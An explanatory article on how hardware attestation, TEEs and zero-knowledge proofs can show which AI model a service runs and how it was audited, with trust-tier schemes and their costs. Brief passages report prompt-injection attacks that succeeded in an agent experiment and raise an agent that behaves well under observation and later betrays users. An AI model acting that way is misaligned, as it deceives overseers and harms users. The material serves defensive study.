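# How reliable are trusted execution and zero-knowledge attestation as evidence about AI models?

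## What are trusted execution, remote attestation and zero-knowledge proofs?

Trusted execution, remote attestation and zero-knowledge proofs are ways to convince a distant party that a computer carried out a particular computation. Trusted execution and remote attestation rely on hardware. A processor runs a program in a protected area and signs a report on what went into it. A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics to let someone prove a statement about secret data without disclosing the data. All three predate today's AI models, but they are relevant to AI because many developers want outsiders to believe claims about a model whose weights (the numbers set by training that determine what the model does) are kept secret.

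Suppose a hospital pays for online access to a language model, and the company providing it says that an independent auditor examined and approved the model. The hospital can send prompts and read answers, but it isn't allowed to see the weights, which are the company's main asset. How can the hospital tell that its prompts go to the audited model and not to a cheaper one?

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5. Buyers have no direct way to check that claim. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a study of such substitution, concluded that software-only checks are "fundamentally unreliable", since statistical tests on text need many queries and miss subtle swaps. A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), compares an endpoint's answers with the probabilities that the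 advertised model assigns to them, but the auditor has to run that model on its own machine, which requires weights the hospital does not have. The hospital lacks inspectability, meaning the ability of an outside party to examine a model's weights, code and training, either directly or through evidence that stands in for examination. Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs could provide that evidence.

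### A computer inside a computer

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read and change everything that runs there. In a cloud data centre, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, has the same power over every customer's virtual machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that stops the machine's operator from reading or changing what runs inside it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer".

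The processor isolates a TEE by blocking other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, from its memory. It also disables breakpoints, traces and similar debugging tools, which an operator could otherwise use to watch or alter the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists this among the defining properties of a TEE. Data are unencrypted while the processor works on them, but an engine in the memory controller encrypts them when they leave for the memory chips, which sit outside the processor. Neither the hypervisor nor the host operating system ever holds the key. The hypervisor still allocates memory and manages the disks, but it handles only encrypted data.

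Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single process and had little memory. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. Developers can move existing software into these with few changes, so they suit AI workloads much better.

Isolation keeps the operator out, but the hospital also needs to know what is inside. For this the hardware takes measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of loaded code or data: a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the file changes, and for which nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same value. A machine starts in stages, and each stage measures the next before handing over control. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for remote attestation, give the example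 of a device whose read-only memory measures the bootloader, which in turn measures the kernel of the operating system. A common way to record such a sequence is a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they load, so a program cannot remove the evidence of one that loaded before it.

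Nothing measures the first component in the sequence. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a "root of trust". It produces no evidence about itself, so someone else, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. The root of trust is part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. Calling these parts "trusted" means that the claim depends on them, whether or not they deserve trust. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system that may or may not justify that choice.

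The last component is a secret key, unique to each chip, that the manufacturer fuses into it. This key usually certifies other keys, which sign the reports. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a signature without the certificates behind it would show only that some key signed the hash.

### One attestation, step by step

Remote attestation combines these parts to produce a signed report that lets a distant party learn what software a machine loaded and on what platform. *RFC 9334* calls the machine under examination the attester, the party that judges its evidence the verifier, and the party that acts on the judgement the relying party. In the example, the company's server is the attester and the hospital is the relying party. The hospital can run the verifier's software itself or use a service it trusts.

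With an Intel TDX machine, which Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide describes, the exchange can run as follows.

1. The verifier picks a nonce, an unpredictable number for one-time use, and sends it to the server. Without it, the company could record a good report once and send the same report for ever.
2. Software in the confidential virtual machine asks the processor for a report. Hardware instructions assemble it from the machine's measurements, its security settings and a field that the virtual machine fills in. The nonce goes into this field, often together with a public key that the virtual machine has just generated.
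3. A small protected program on the same server, the quoting enclave, checks that the report comes from this server and signs it. Intel calls the signed report a quote.
4. The verifier checks the signature and then the certificate chain. Each certificate is a signed statement by one key about another, and the chain ends at Intel's own certificate authority, whose public key the verifier already holds. If the chain is intact, the signature traces back to a genuine Intel processor.
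5. The verifier compares the contents with what it expects. The nonce must be the one it sent. The measurements must match reference values, the known-good hashes of the approved software. The versions of the firmware and of the other parts of the trusted computing base must be recent enough.
6. The verifier issues a result, and the hospital decides, under its own policy, whether to send patient data.

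The public key in step 2 ties the report to the conversation that follows. The hospital encrypts its prompts so that only the holder of the matching private key can read them, and that private key exists only inside the virtual machine.

A nonce shows only that the machine signed the report after the verifier chose that number. The measurements in the report may be much older, since many date from when the machine started, and *RFC 9334* leaves it to the signer to make sure they are still accurate.

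The hospital needs a reference value for a model that it is not allowed to see. In the design of Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor's tests run inside a TEE, which then publishes an attestation linking a hash of the model to the test result. When the company later starts its service, the TEE hashes the weights that the company loads and stops if the hash differs from the published one. The hospital can then compare hashes without seeing the weights.

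### How a GPU joins

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), but the protection described so far covers only the main processor. Unlike a disk or network card, which can carry encrypted data without reading them, a GPU has to calculate with the weights and prompts, so it needs them unencrypted in its own memory. The operator can also access the cable or circuit board that connects the two processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how NVIDIA extends protection to the GPU. NVIDIA's GPU protection cannot work alone, so the GPU joins a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and the two form one protected domain. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page lists support on the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms.

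*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the steps that come before a GPU runs programs in confidential mode. The GPU first starts in this mode and runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU then agree on a key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which keeps the key secret even if others can read the messages. Attestation of the GPU follows, and computing programs may start on the GPU only after attestation succeeds.

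The GPU's attestation resembles the one above, except that the virtual machine is now the verifier. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports, and a certificate chain links that key to NVIDIA. The verifier replaces the top certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one, and checks with NVIDIA's servers whether the other certificates have been revoked. It then fetches the report, which has room for 64 records with hashes of firmware and configuration, and compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA signs and distributes.

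From then on, the two sides pass data through shared memory that the operator can see, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. The sender encrypts the data before writing it there, and the receiver copies it into protected memory before decrypting it. If the main processor and the GPU both support a newer set of protocols, the link itself carries encrypted traffic and the buffer is unnecessary. In servers with several GPUs, another link, NVLink, connects the GPUs to each other. NVIDIA leaves it unencrypted in its multi-GPU mode for Hopper but encrypts it on Blackwell.

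The hospital therefore needs both a quote from the main processor and a report from the GPU, because the quote does not establish the state of the GPU and the GPU report does not establish what software is using the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a relying party that checks both together, and Intel (2026) offers a service that appraises both in a single workflow.

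### Proof without hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital would get its answer without any special chip. In such a proof, one party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it.

A familiar illustration of a zero-knowledge proof involves a colour-blind man with two balls that look the same to him. A friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend is right every time. If they are the same, the friend can only guess, and the chance of being right twenty times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the man is convinced that the balls differ, but he still does not know which is red,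 because the friend has only told him whether he swapped them, which he already knew.

Proofs about computations follow the same pattern. In the standard form, set out in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), there is a public statement x, a secret witness w, and a relation R that fixes which witnesses make which statements true. The prover shows that it has a w for which (x, w) belongs to R. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this to evaluating a language model. The statement contains the model's architecture, the test sequences, a short value that stands for the weights, and the claimed score, while the witness contains the weights and the intermediate results of the computation. For the hospital, the statement would contain its prompt and the answer it received. Before the prover can produce a proof, somebody has to write the relation as a circuit,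 a set of arithmetic constraints, and for large models this makes proofs computationally demanding.

Such a proof system must have three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no cheating prover can get the verifier to accept it, except with negligible probability. The man with the balls could push the chance of error as low as he liked by adding rounds, and cryptographers choose their parameters to the same end.
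- Zero knowledge: the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

Two refinements of soundness matter for models. In the classical definition, which *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) restates, soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Many practical systems, including the kind in *zkLLMPoT*, guarantee it only against provers with realistic resources. Cryptographers call such systems arguments, and their soundness depends on some mathematical problem being hard to solve. The second refinement, knowledge soundness, requires that a prover who convinces the verifier possess a witness, rather than just that one exists.

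The short value that stands for the weights is a commitment. The company computes com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the set of weights and ρ is a fresh random number, and publishes com. A commitment scheme is hiding if com reveals nothing about m, and binding if nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different values of m. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that decides claims with a secret model. Hiding lets the insurer publish the commitment without revealing the model. Each decision after the audit comes with a proof that the model in the audited commitment produced it, so binding prevents the insurer from passing the audit with one model and deciding claims with another.

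Commitments are also why knowledge soundness is needed. A commitment that hides its contents well may in principle match a vast number of different messages, even though nobody could find two of them. The statement "some weights behind this commitment give this answer" could then be true of almost any answer. The proof therefore has to show that the company holds such weights, and binding ensures that it can hold only one set that matches the commitment.

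### Forged and misread evidence

Even if every check on an attestation or proof succeeds, the hospital can still end up with a false belief in two quite different ways.

Forged evidence passes verification even though the event it reports did not happen. For example, a thief who has copied the signing key out of a genuine processor can use an ordinary computer to write a report with the audited software's measurements and the hospital's nonce, then sign it. The signature is valid and the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, but no TEE ever loaded that software. This is why *RFC 9334* calls the confidentiality of the signing key "vital" and also discusses protecting the key at the factory where it enters the chip. The counterpart for a zero-knowledge proof is a failure of soundness, in which a verifier accepts a false statement.

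Evidence is misread when it is genuine but the reader takes it to show more than it does. Suppose the hospital checks an authentic report, finds that the measurements match the company's published program, and concludes that nobody keeps its patients' data. However, the published program contains an instruction to copy each prompt to another server. The report is still accurate, because the hardware measured that instruction along with the rest of the program. Gloria Z similarly argues that when a service's users did not write its code, proof that the code runs unaltered may guarantee either privacy or that the operator retains everything, and only somebody who reads the code can tell which.

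The terms "attestation" and "soundness" can lead readers to overestimate what has been verified. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* guide defines attestation as technical assurances about properties such as a model's "performance, fairness, robustness, and transparency". An Intel quote contains measurements, version numbers and a nonce, but no information about fairness. A manager who understands the word in RAND's broad sense could receive a valid quote and believe that somebody had tested the model. "Soundness" carries a similar risk. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes how to prove in zero knowledge that a system has passed a formal check, and warns readers not to confuse the soundness of the proof system with the soundness of the check.

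The two failures need different fixes. To prevent forgery, a manufacturer can revoke a stolen key or fix a chip, and a programmer can correct a faulty verifier. None of this would have helped the hospital that misread its report, because better cryptography would only have given it stronger evidence that the copying program was running. The hospital needed a different program or a narrower conclusion. Either failure can undermine a trust tier, which is the level of permission or reliance an AI system receives based on the evidence about it.

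## How would trust tiers based on inspectability work?

With trust tiers, the hospital from the earlier example might let an unknown model answer questions about visiting hours, let a better-documented one summarise patient records, and let only the models it has most reason to trust propose changes to prescriptions. If the tiers were based on inspectability, a model's tier would depend on how closely outsiders can examine it. A model with public weights, code and training records would reach the top tier. A model with private weights could still reach a high tier if its company supplied an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof instead, and a private model with neither would stay in the bottom tier.

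This arrangement would reward openness without forcing companies to give up their main asset. However, it works only if the hospital can learn from the substitute what it would have learned from an examination, and that depends on what the hospital wanted to find out.

### Access, identity and behaviour

A tier could reward three different things: access to the model, evidence of its identity, or evidence of its behaviour.

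Access means that the hospital, or someone working for it, can run the model freely or look inside it. With the weights on its own machines, the hospital can test the model on its own cases and retest it whenever a new concern comes up. But if the company offers an open model over the internet, the hospital can study the published weights and still not know whether the company's server uses them.

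Evidence of identity fills that gap by tying the service to one particular model. It can be an attestation that covers a hash of the weights, or a proof that the weights behind a commitment produced a given answer. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) warn in *AI Identity* that "identity" can refer to several things. A model's identity lies in its weights, architecture and training. An agent, meaning an AI system set up to carry out tasks, also has a system prompt (its standing instructions) and a set of tools. Two services that run the same weights have the same model identity and the same weight hash, even if the system prompt of one tells it to favour a sponsor's drugs.

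Evidence of behaviour includes test scores, audit reports and records of past performance. The hospital ultimately cares about behaviour, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential for what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, partly because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. Developers often publish test results in a model card, which also describes the training data and intended uses, but nothing cryptographically links the card to the deployed model.

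The hospital needs evidence of both which model the service runs and how that model behaves. A test result applies to the company's service only if the service runs the tested model, and even perfect evidence of which model is running may point to one that nobody has tested. The audit design of Schnabl and colleagues, described above, links the two kinds of evidence by publishing a test score with a hash of the tested weights.

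Even with this combination, an attested private model can match an open one only on questions that somebody has already examined. Suppose the auditor measured accuracy but never looked at the training data, and the hospital later wonders whether the data included the test questions. The hospital could check this itself if the training records were open, but with only an attested score, it has to persuade the company to allow another audit.

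### Schemes that rank actions by harm

None of the schemes described here ties its tiers to inspectability. Their designers rank actions by the harm an error could cause and require stronger evidence as the potential harm grows. The resulting rules can resemble tiers based on inspectability, because a system's evidence still determines its permissions. For example, if large payments require a hardware attestation, a system without one cannot make them. But none of these schemes counts public weights in a model's favor.

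*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many independent computers). It is meant to let agents from different organisations deal with each other without knowing each other first. It describes trust as "pluggable and tiered, with security proportional to value at risk", for tasks ranging from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. Developers could choose between client feedback, attestations from TEEs, and re-execution by validators, who run the job again and lose a deposit if they answer dishonestly. A later revision on Ethereum's standards site added zkML, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a committed model produced an output.

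The standard includes registries for identity, reputation and validation. An agent's owner or operator can request a check of the agent's work by naming a validator and pointing to the relevant data. The validator, which can be a program on the blockchain, returns a score from 0 to 100. The validation registry records the score but doesn't act on it. The standard sets no minimum score for any task and leaves penalties for dishonest validators to outside protocols. A hospital that wanted to hire the agent would have to decide which validators to believe and whether a score of 60 is good enough. Because the owner or operator picks the validator, an average over all validators is weak evidence, though readers of the registry can filter by validator.

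A company called AgentChain describes one such outside protocol in the public *ERC-8004* discussion thread. The client pays into escrow, and the worker locks up collateral before returning a result. Anyone can then dispute the result within a set period. The two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, a proof settles that step, and the loser forfeits its collateral.

Re-execution depends indirectly on inspectability, because a validator can repeat a computation only if it can obtain the model. Any validator can check an open model this way, but a company with private weights has to share them with the validator or use a TEE or zkML.

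A single number is also easy to misread. In the *ERC-8004* thread, the operator of another kind of validator gives an example in which it returns 78 to mean 78% confidence in a verdict of "caution" on a proposed action. A reader who saw only the number could mistake this warning for a good score. The 78 would also appear in the same field as a 100 from a validator that had checked an attestation, with only an optional tag to distinguish them. Other contributors argue for keeping several claims separate: that an agent has a stable identity, that somebody authorised it to act, that a particular program ran, and that the agent has behaved well in the past.

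For now, the dispute over scores is mostly about a future system. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that the identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026, but the validation registry went back for rework and is missing from the official deployment. That leaves mainly client feedback, which Singh says has several weaknesses. Accounts are free, so fake reviews are cheap. An owner can sell an agent's identity along with its good reputation. A model update can also change an agent's behaviour overnight, so old reviews no longer describe the current system.

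### What evidence should a dangerous action require?

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compared ERC-8004 with several other protocols for agents and sorted their grounds for trust into six models:

- Brief: credentials that others can verify, usually signed by a third party.
- Claim: the agent's own description of itself.
- Proof: cryptographic or hardware evidence, including zero-knowledge proofs and TEE attestations.
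- Stake: collateral that the agent loses if it breaks the rules.
- Reputation: feedback from earlier clients.
- Constraint: technical limits on what the agent can do.

Hu and Rong concluded that none of the six trust models is enough by itself. For high-impact actions, they recommend requiring Proof and Stake, in addition to tight limits on what the agent can reach. Reputation may help rank the agents that qualify, but it never replaces a proof. The platform running the agent would enforce this by intercepting any attempted action beyond the agent's current tier and carrying out the stronger checks before allowing it. Hu and Rong also want trust to reset when a model's weights or owner change.

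Hu and Rong's reasons for combining models are more useful than their ranking. They write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment", so an agent can prove that it faithfully followed a harmful policy. Collateral gives the agent's owner a reason to avoid harm, but someone has to detect the fault, and the penalty comes after the damage. It does little against an attacker willing to lose the money. Technical limits work whatever the agent's intentions are, but a sandbox can have holes, and an agent with too few permissions is not much use. These are arguments about designs, and Hu and Rong did not build or test their tiers.

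Two later proposals specify which evidence about the model each level requires. *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, addresses the hospital's original problem, the quiet substitution of a cheaper model. *AZR* (Virani, 2026) proposes Adaptive zkTEE Rollups, a system that calculates a risk score for each query to a model and uses it to choose the checks. The table compares their levels with those of Hu and Rong.

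| Potential harm | Hu and Rong | Krishnan and colleagues | Virani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | The agent's own description and any credentials | No evidence about the computation | TEE attestation |
| Moderate | Signed requests and a small deposit | No evidence about the computation | TEE attestation, with challengers who can re-run the model |
| High | Attestation, zero-knowledge proof or agreement among validators, with a larger stake | TEE attestation | TEE attestation, challengers and a zkML proof |
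| Critical | All mechanisms together, with human oversight and hard limits | TEE attestation and a zkML proof | No separate level |

In the last two columns, Krishnan and colleagues treat an attestation as enough for a financial decision, while Virani makes the same attestation the minimum for any query, even a casual question to a chatbot. They differ partly because Virani plans for the chance that an attack on the hardware succeeds, while Krishnan and colleagues place such attacks outside the usual threat model. Which of them is right depends on how easily someone can forge an attestation.

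### Who checks, and when

In the design of Krishnan and colleagues, each record in a log contains a hash of the model's weights and configuration, a hash of its output, and either a TEE quote or a zero-knowledge proof. Whoever receives a request from an agent also receives an access token, a signed credential containing one short hash that covers the whole log. The recipient, or its policy software, is responsible for checking the records and writes its own rules about what to refuse. One example rule in the draft allows money transfers only if every record comes with TEE evidence.

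The receiving party does not have to check the records before it acts. Krishnan and colleagues consider the signed hash in the token enough to decide on a request when it arrives, and they leave individual proofs to be checked in a later audit. A bad proof might therefore be discovered only after the action it was meant to justify. If the log is unavailable, Krishnan and colleagues recommend refusing regulated work, such as finance and healthcare, and letting lower-risk work continue with a note that the check is missing.

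Another difficulty is that, by the draft's figures, no large language model could qualify for the critical level. That level requires a zkML proof as well as an attestation, and the draft puts the practical limit of zkML at about 100 million parameters (individual weights), while it describes TEEs as suitable for models of over 100 billion. The draft expired on 19 September 2026, but a follow-up from June, *AFiR SPICE Profile* (Rotzin, 2026), describes a production system that implements the draft's main element.

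Virani gives the checking to a program on a blockchain. The risk score of a query q is

R(q) = αV(q) + βA(q) + γD(q)

where V is the money at stake, A reflects doubts about the computer's operator and its attestation, and D is the sensitivity of the data. Each of the three runs from 0 to 1, and the weights α, β and γ add up to 1. A score below 0.30 calls for an attestation alone. From 0.30, challengers may also re-run the computation and dispute the answer, and from 0.70 the operator must supply a zkML proof as well. The blockchain program rejects an answer whose evidence doesn't verify, and an operator who loses a dispute forfeits a deposit.

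For the riskiest queries, the user immediately gets a provisional answer backed by a TEE attestation, and the proof follows later. As with the draft, the user may act before the proof exists, and until it does, the top tier offers no more than the tiers below it. Virani estimates a delay of about 48 minutes for a language model with seven billion parameters. This looks like an average over all queries, because a single proof takes four hours in the same paper and one fifth of queries need one, which averages to exactly 48 minutes per query. If so, a risky query would wait the full four hours.

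Virani says that weights in the middle tier stay sealed inside the TEE, but challengers need them to re-run the model. A company would have to give challengers the weights or go without independent challenges, so this tier suits open models far better than private ones.

Choosing checks by risk lowers costs. Virani reports a 61% reduction in blockchain fees compared with proving every answer from BERT-Base, a small language model. This seems too high. The paper's formula gives a saving of about half, with an average of 136,000 units per query instead of 265,000, and that is before it adds a charge for batching. The proving times for the larger models are projections, and the accuracy of the risk score is uncertain too. Virani fitted the score to 10,000 artificial queries labelled by the same policy that defined risk, and acknowledges that this makes the validation circular. Even on those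 labels, 4.3% of the high-risk queries ended up in the middle tier. Someone who wants weaker checks could also understate the value of a request or split it into smaller ones. Virani proposes deposits to discourage understatement, but splitting remains an open problem.

### A test of model substitution

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system with no tiers, which refuses any request that fails a check. Nguyen and Husain ran an experiment on substitution, simulating eight organisations whose agents handled student records. Before an agent's model ran, a monitor compared the model, one of its tools and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions, and stopped the request if anything differed.

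The substitution test replaced the model behind the registrar's agent with GPT-3.5-Turbo. It covered five approved models, five wordings of the request and three repetitions, for 75 trials. Without the check, nothing stopped the substituted model in any trial, because it did the job competently and gave no sign that it was the wrong one. With the check, the monitor stopped it every time. The check also raised the share of attacks stopped from 27% to 100% when the system prompt was altered.

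These results assume honest reporting. The whole simulation ran as a single process, and the monitor took the model's identity from that process, with no signature or protected hardware. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor with accurate information can block the wrong model, but a dishonest operator would report the approved one. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their system cannot detect false reports from a compromised machine. Their released software lets one organisation check signed reports from another, but the experiment didn't use that feature, and the reports still come from the machine that runs the agent. The 100% figure therefore offers the hospital no reassurance if it suspects the company itself of substituting the model.

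The same experiment also shows that verifying an agent's model and system prompt does not guarantee good behaviour. Nguyen and Husain included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. With all the checks on, about half of these attacks still succeeded against the right model with the right system prompt, the same rate as without any checks.

### Does trust require inspection?

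All these schemes assume that evidence about what is running inside a system should count towards trust. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people don't need to look inside a system because its behaviour is what matters. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients gradually learn to rely on their pacemakers.

Shen treats an AI model as a fixed function f that always gives the same output for the same input, counting any random numbers as part of the input. To trust it is to expect it to fulfil a contract, which consists of the inputs D it will meet in use, the tasks T that measure its performance, and a rule S that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its trustworthiness is then

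P(S(f, T, D) = 1 | B)

which is the probability of success given the available evidence B about its behaviour. Shen then distinguishes four levels of access. At level 0 a person doesn't know that the model exists. At level 1 they know of it but can run it only in a limited way. Level 2 lets them run it at will, and level 3 also lets them understand its inner workings. Anyone at level 2 can run the model on samples from D and measure how well it does, so level 2 is enough and level 3 is unnecessary.

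Shen also argues that a complex model must be tested by running it, even when its inner workings are understood. Programmers test software even after reading the code, and drugs with promising chemistry must still go through trials. Explanations can also do harm. In experiments Shen cites, people relied too heavily on transparent models, even when these performed worse, and were less able to correct their mistakes.

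The conclusion follows from the definitions, but a remote customer doesn't meet them. The hospital cannot run the model at will. Its position is close to Shen's example of level 1 access, a closed model behind a web application that limits the number of queries. The hospital also cannot assume that f stays fixed. It might test the audited model on Monday and receive answers from a cheaper one on Tuesday, and the substitution experiment by Nguyen and Husain suggests that the answers alone may not reveal the switch. Shen sets aside cases where someone must trust both a tool and the people who deploy it as a harder problem, and says that regulation and transparency about engineering practices will be crucial in such cases.

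The reply is also persuasive when someone can run the model freely, because they still can't try every input, and the inputs that matter may be rare or hard to foresee. Hu and Rong raise the possibility of an agent that behaves well under observation and betrays its users later. Shen concedes that testing can take enormous effort, and that looking inside the model can require less data and reveal problems before anyone has stated precisely what the model should do. In one of Shen's examples, an analysis showed that an image classifier recognised chocolate sauce by the spoons in the picture, which was enough to predict that it would fail on sauce without a spoon.

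Shen is probably right about a narrow task with plenty of realistic test cases and a model that stays the same. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose model on someone else's server, but even there it changes the reason for putting open models in a high tier. Open weights deserve credit largely because anyone can run them at will, and this credit should depend on whether anyone has tested them. A private model could earn much of it too, if the company allowed unrestricted testing and could show that the tested model was the one in service. Attestations and proofs would then only have to establish that the model had not changed since the tests, which is a smaller task than replacing inspection.

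## What can a trusted execution environment attest about a model?

A TEE can sign claims about a model's accuracy, its training data or the source of a single answer, even though processors have no built-in test for any of these. The program inside the TEE hashes the model, runs a test and puts the results into the field of the attestation report that software can fill in, so the hardware's signature covers them too. This is called property attestation when the results concern a stated property of a model or dataset, such as an accuracy score or a training procedure.

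Somebody still has to read the code, as with the program that copied the hospital's prompts, because if the code calculates accuracy wrongly, the wrong figure will still have a valid signature.

### From the audit to the hospital's prompt

Secret files enter the TEE in the same way in each of the three steps of Schnabl and colleagues' audit design. The TEE starts from a public software image and publishes an attestation that includes a new public key. The company checks the attestation, encrypts its weights with that key, and uploads them.

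1. Preparation (optional). TEEs may have too little memory for the full model, so the TEE can quantise it, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. It then signs the hashes of the original and the quantised model together.
2. Audit. The auditor and a regulator agree on test code and a dataset, which the auditor uploads in encrypted form. The company cannot see the test questions and the auditor cannot copy the weights. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the audit cannot interfere with the rest of the program. It publishes a single overall score and an attestation in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can quietly edit.
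3. Service. A new TEE downloads the earlier attestations, includes them in its own, and refuses weights with the wrong hash. The hospital checks this attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. It receives the answer with a further attestation that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. If the answer is harmful, the hospital can show this to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

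The audit attestation should tie the score to the model and the tests, but in the published pseudocode the TEE signs only the hashes of the model and the tests and publishes the score separately. Anyone who could alter the score on its way to the log could pair a false score with a genuine attestation. An implementation can prevent this by including the score in the signed data.

The preparation step also allows the company to audit the quantised model and then serve the full one. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit as a valid approximation, but the hospital would see a score from a different set of weights. In their tests, a 4-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the 16-bit version scored 58.9% with a somewhat different setup. A hospital should therefore check which version the auditor tested.

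### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which offered no GPU. They ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, on four CPU cores. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (which tests summaries), and ToxicChat (which tests replies to messages that may provoke harmful content).

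The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 2.04 on an ordinary machine with the same number of cores and 202 on an L40S GPU. Isolation slowed the model by about 10% but more than doubled the price, because the enclave needed a larger machine. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the ordinary machine and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU matches the ordinary machine. At the same prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

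Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with confidential computing to cut the overhead to as little as five times. They noted that such GPUs could not yet work together, but the Blackwell systems described earlier can.

Audits in enclaves have also moved beyond public models. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a trial on H100 GPUs with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using an open model in place of Anthropic's own. In August 2026, OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reported a pilot with Google DeepMind in which both sides used real confidential assets. But a hospital also needs the service step, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four major vendors it examined offered NVIDIA's confidential computing through its model API.

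### Attesting data and training

A test score leaves open how the company trained the model. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, introduced a way to attest this as well. Their system turns the claims in model cards and in datasheets, which describe training data, into signed statements. It covers:

- the distribution of an attribute in the training data, such as the ratio of women to men;
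- training, meaning that a model came from a particular dataset, architecture and group of settings;
- accuracy, fairness, and robustness, which is accuracy on inputs altered to fool the model;
- the source of an answer, meaning that a particular model produced it from a particular input.

For accuracy, a program in the TEE runs the model M on N test examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y, and calculates

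A = (1/N) Σ 1[M(x) = y]

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The signature covers A, the hash of the model, the hash of the test set, and a label for the type of attestation.

Matching hashes link these statements. Suppose the hospital has attestations for a model's training, its accuracy and one of its answers. If the same model hash appears in all three, the hospital can conclude that the model that produced the answer was trained on the stated dataset and reached the stated accuracy.

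The chain still depends on outside judgement. A hash identifies a test set but doesn't show whether the test is good, so Duddu and colleagues rely on a trusted certifier to confirm that a dataset suits a task. The verifier also needs a list of which programs may attest to which properties. Otherwise the company could write a program that always reports 99% accuracy and run it in a genuine TEE.

Even an approved program may have bugs. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one record. An attestation can confirm that the company used the method, but not that the code implemented it correctly.

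*LAMINATOR* reports tests on Intel SGX with small models of 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters. Measurement and attestation added at most 0.35% to the time for training and accuracy tests, and about 2% for data distributions. The overhead was much higher for single answers, reaching 3,955% for the smallest model, because signing took about 30 milliseconds and the model needed less than one millisecond to load and answer.

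Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a signing key once and then using it in software to sign each answer. The remaining overhead is 17% to 117%, which the paper lists as 0.17% to 1.17% because it mistakenly adds a percent sign to the ratios. The highest overhead was for the smallest model, where the extra work added 0.88 milliseconds to the original 0.75.

### When the data do not fit

*LAMINATOR* cannot handle large language models, which need GPUs and use datasets too big for protected memory. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to these models, using an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The signed evidence includes the GPU's own attestation. The system also covers operations such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), quantisation and whole chat sessions.

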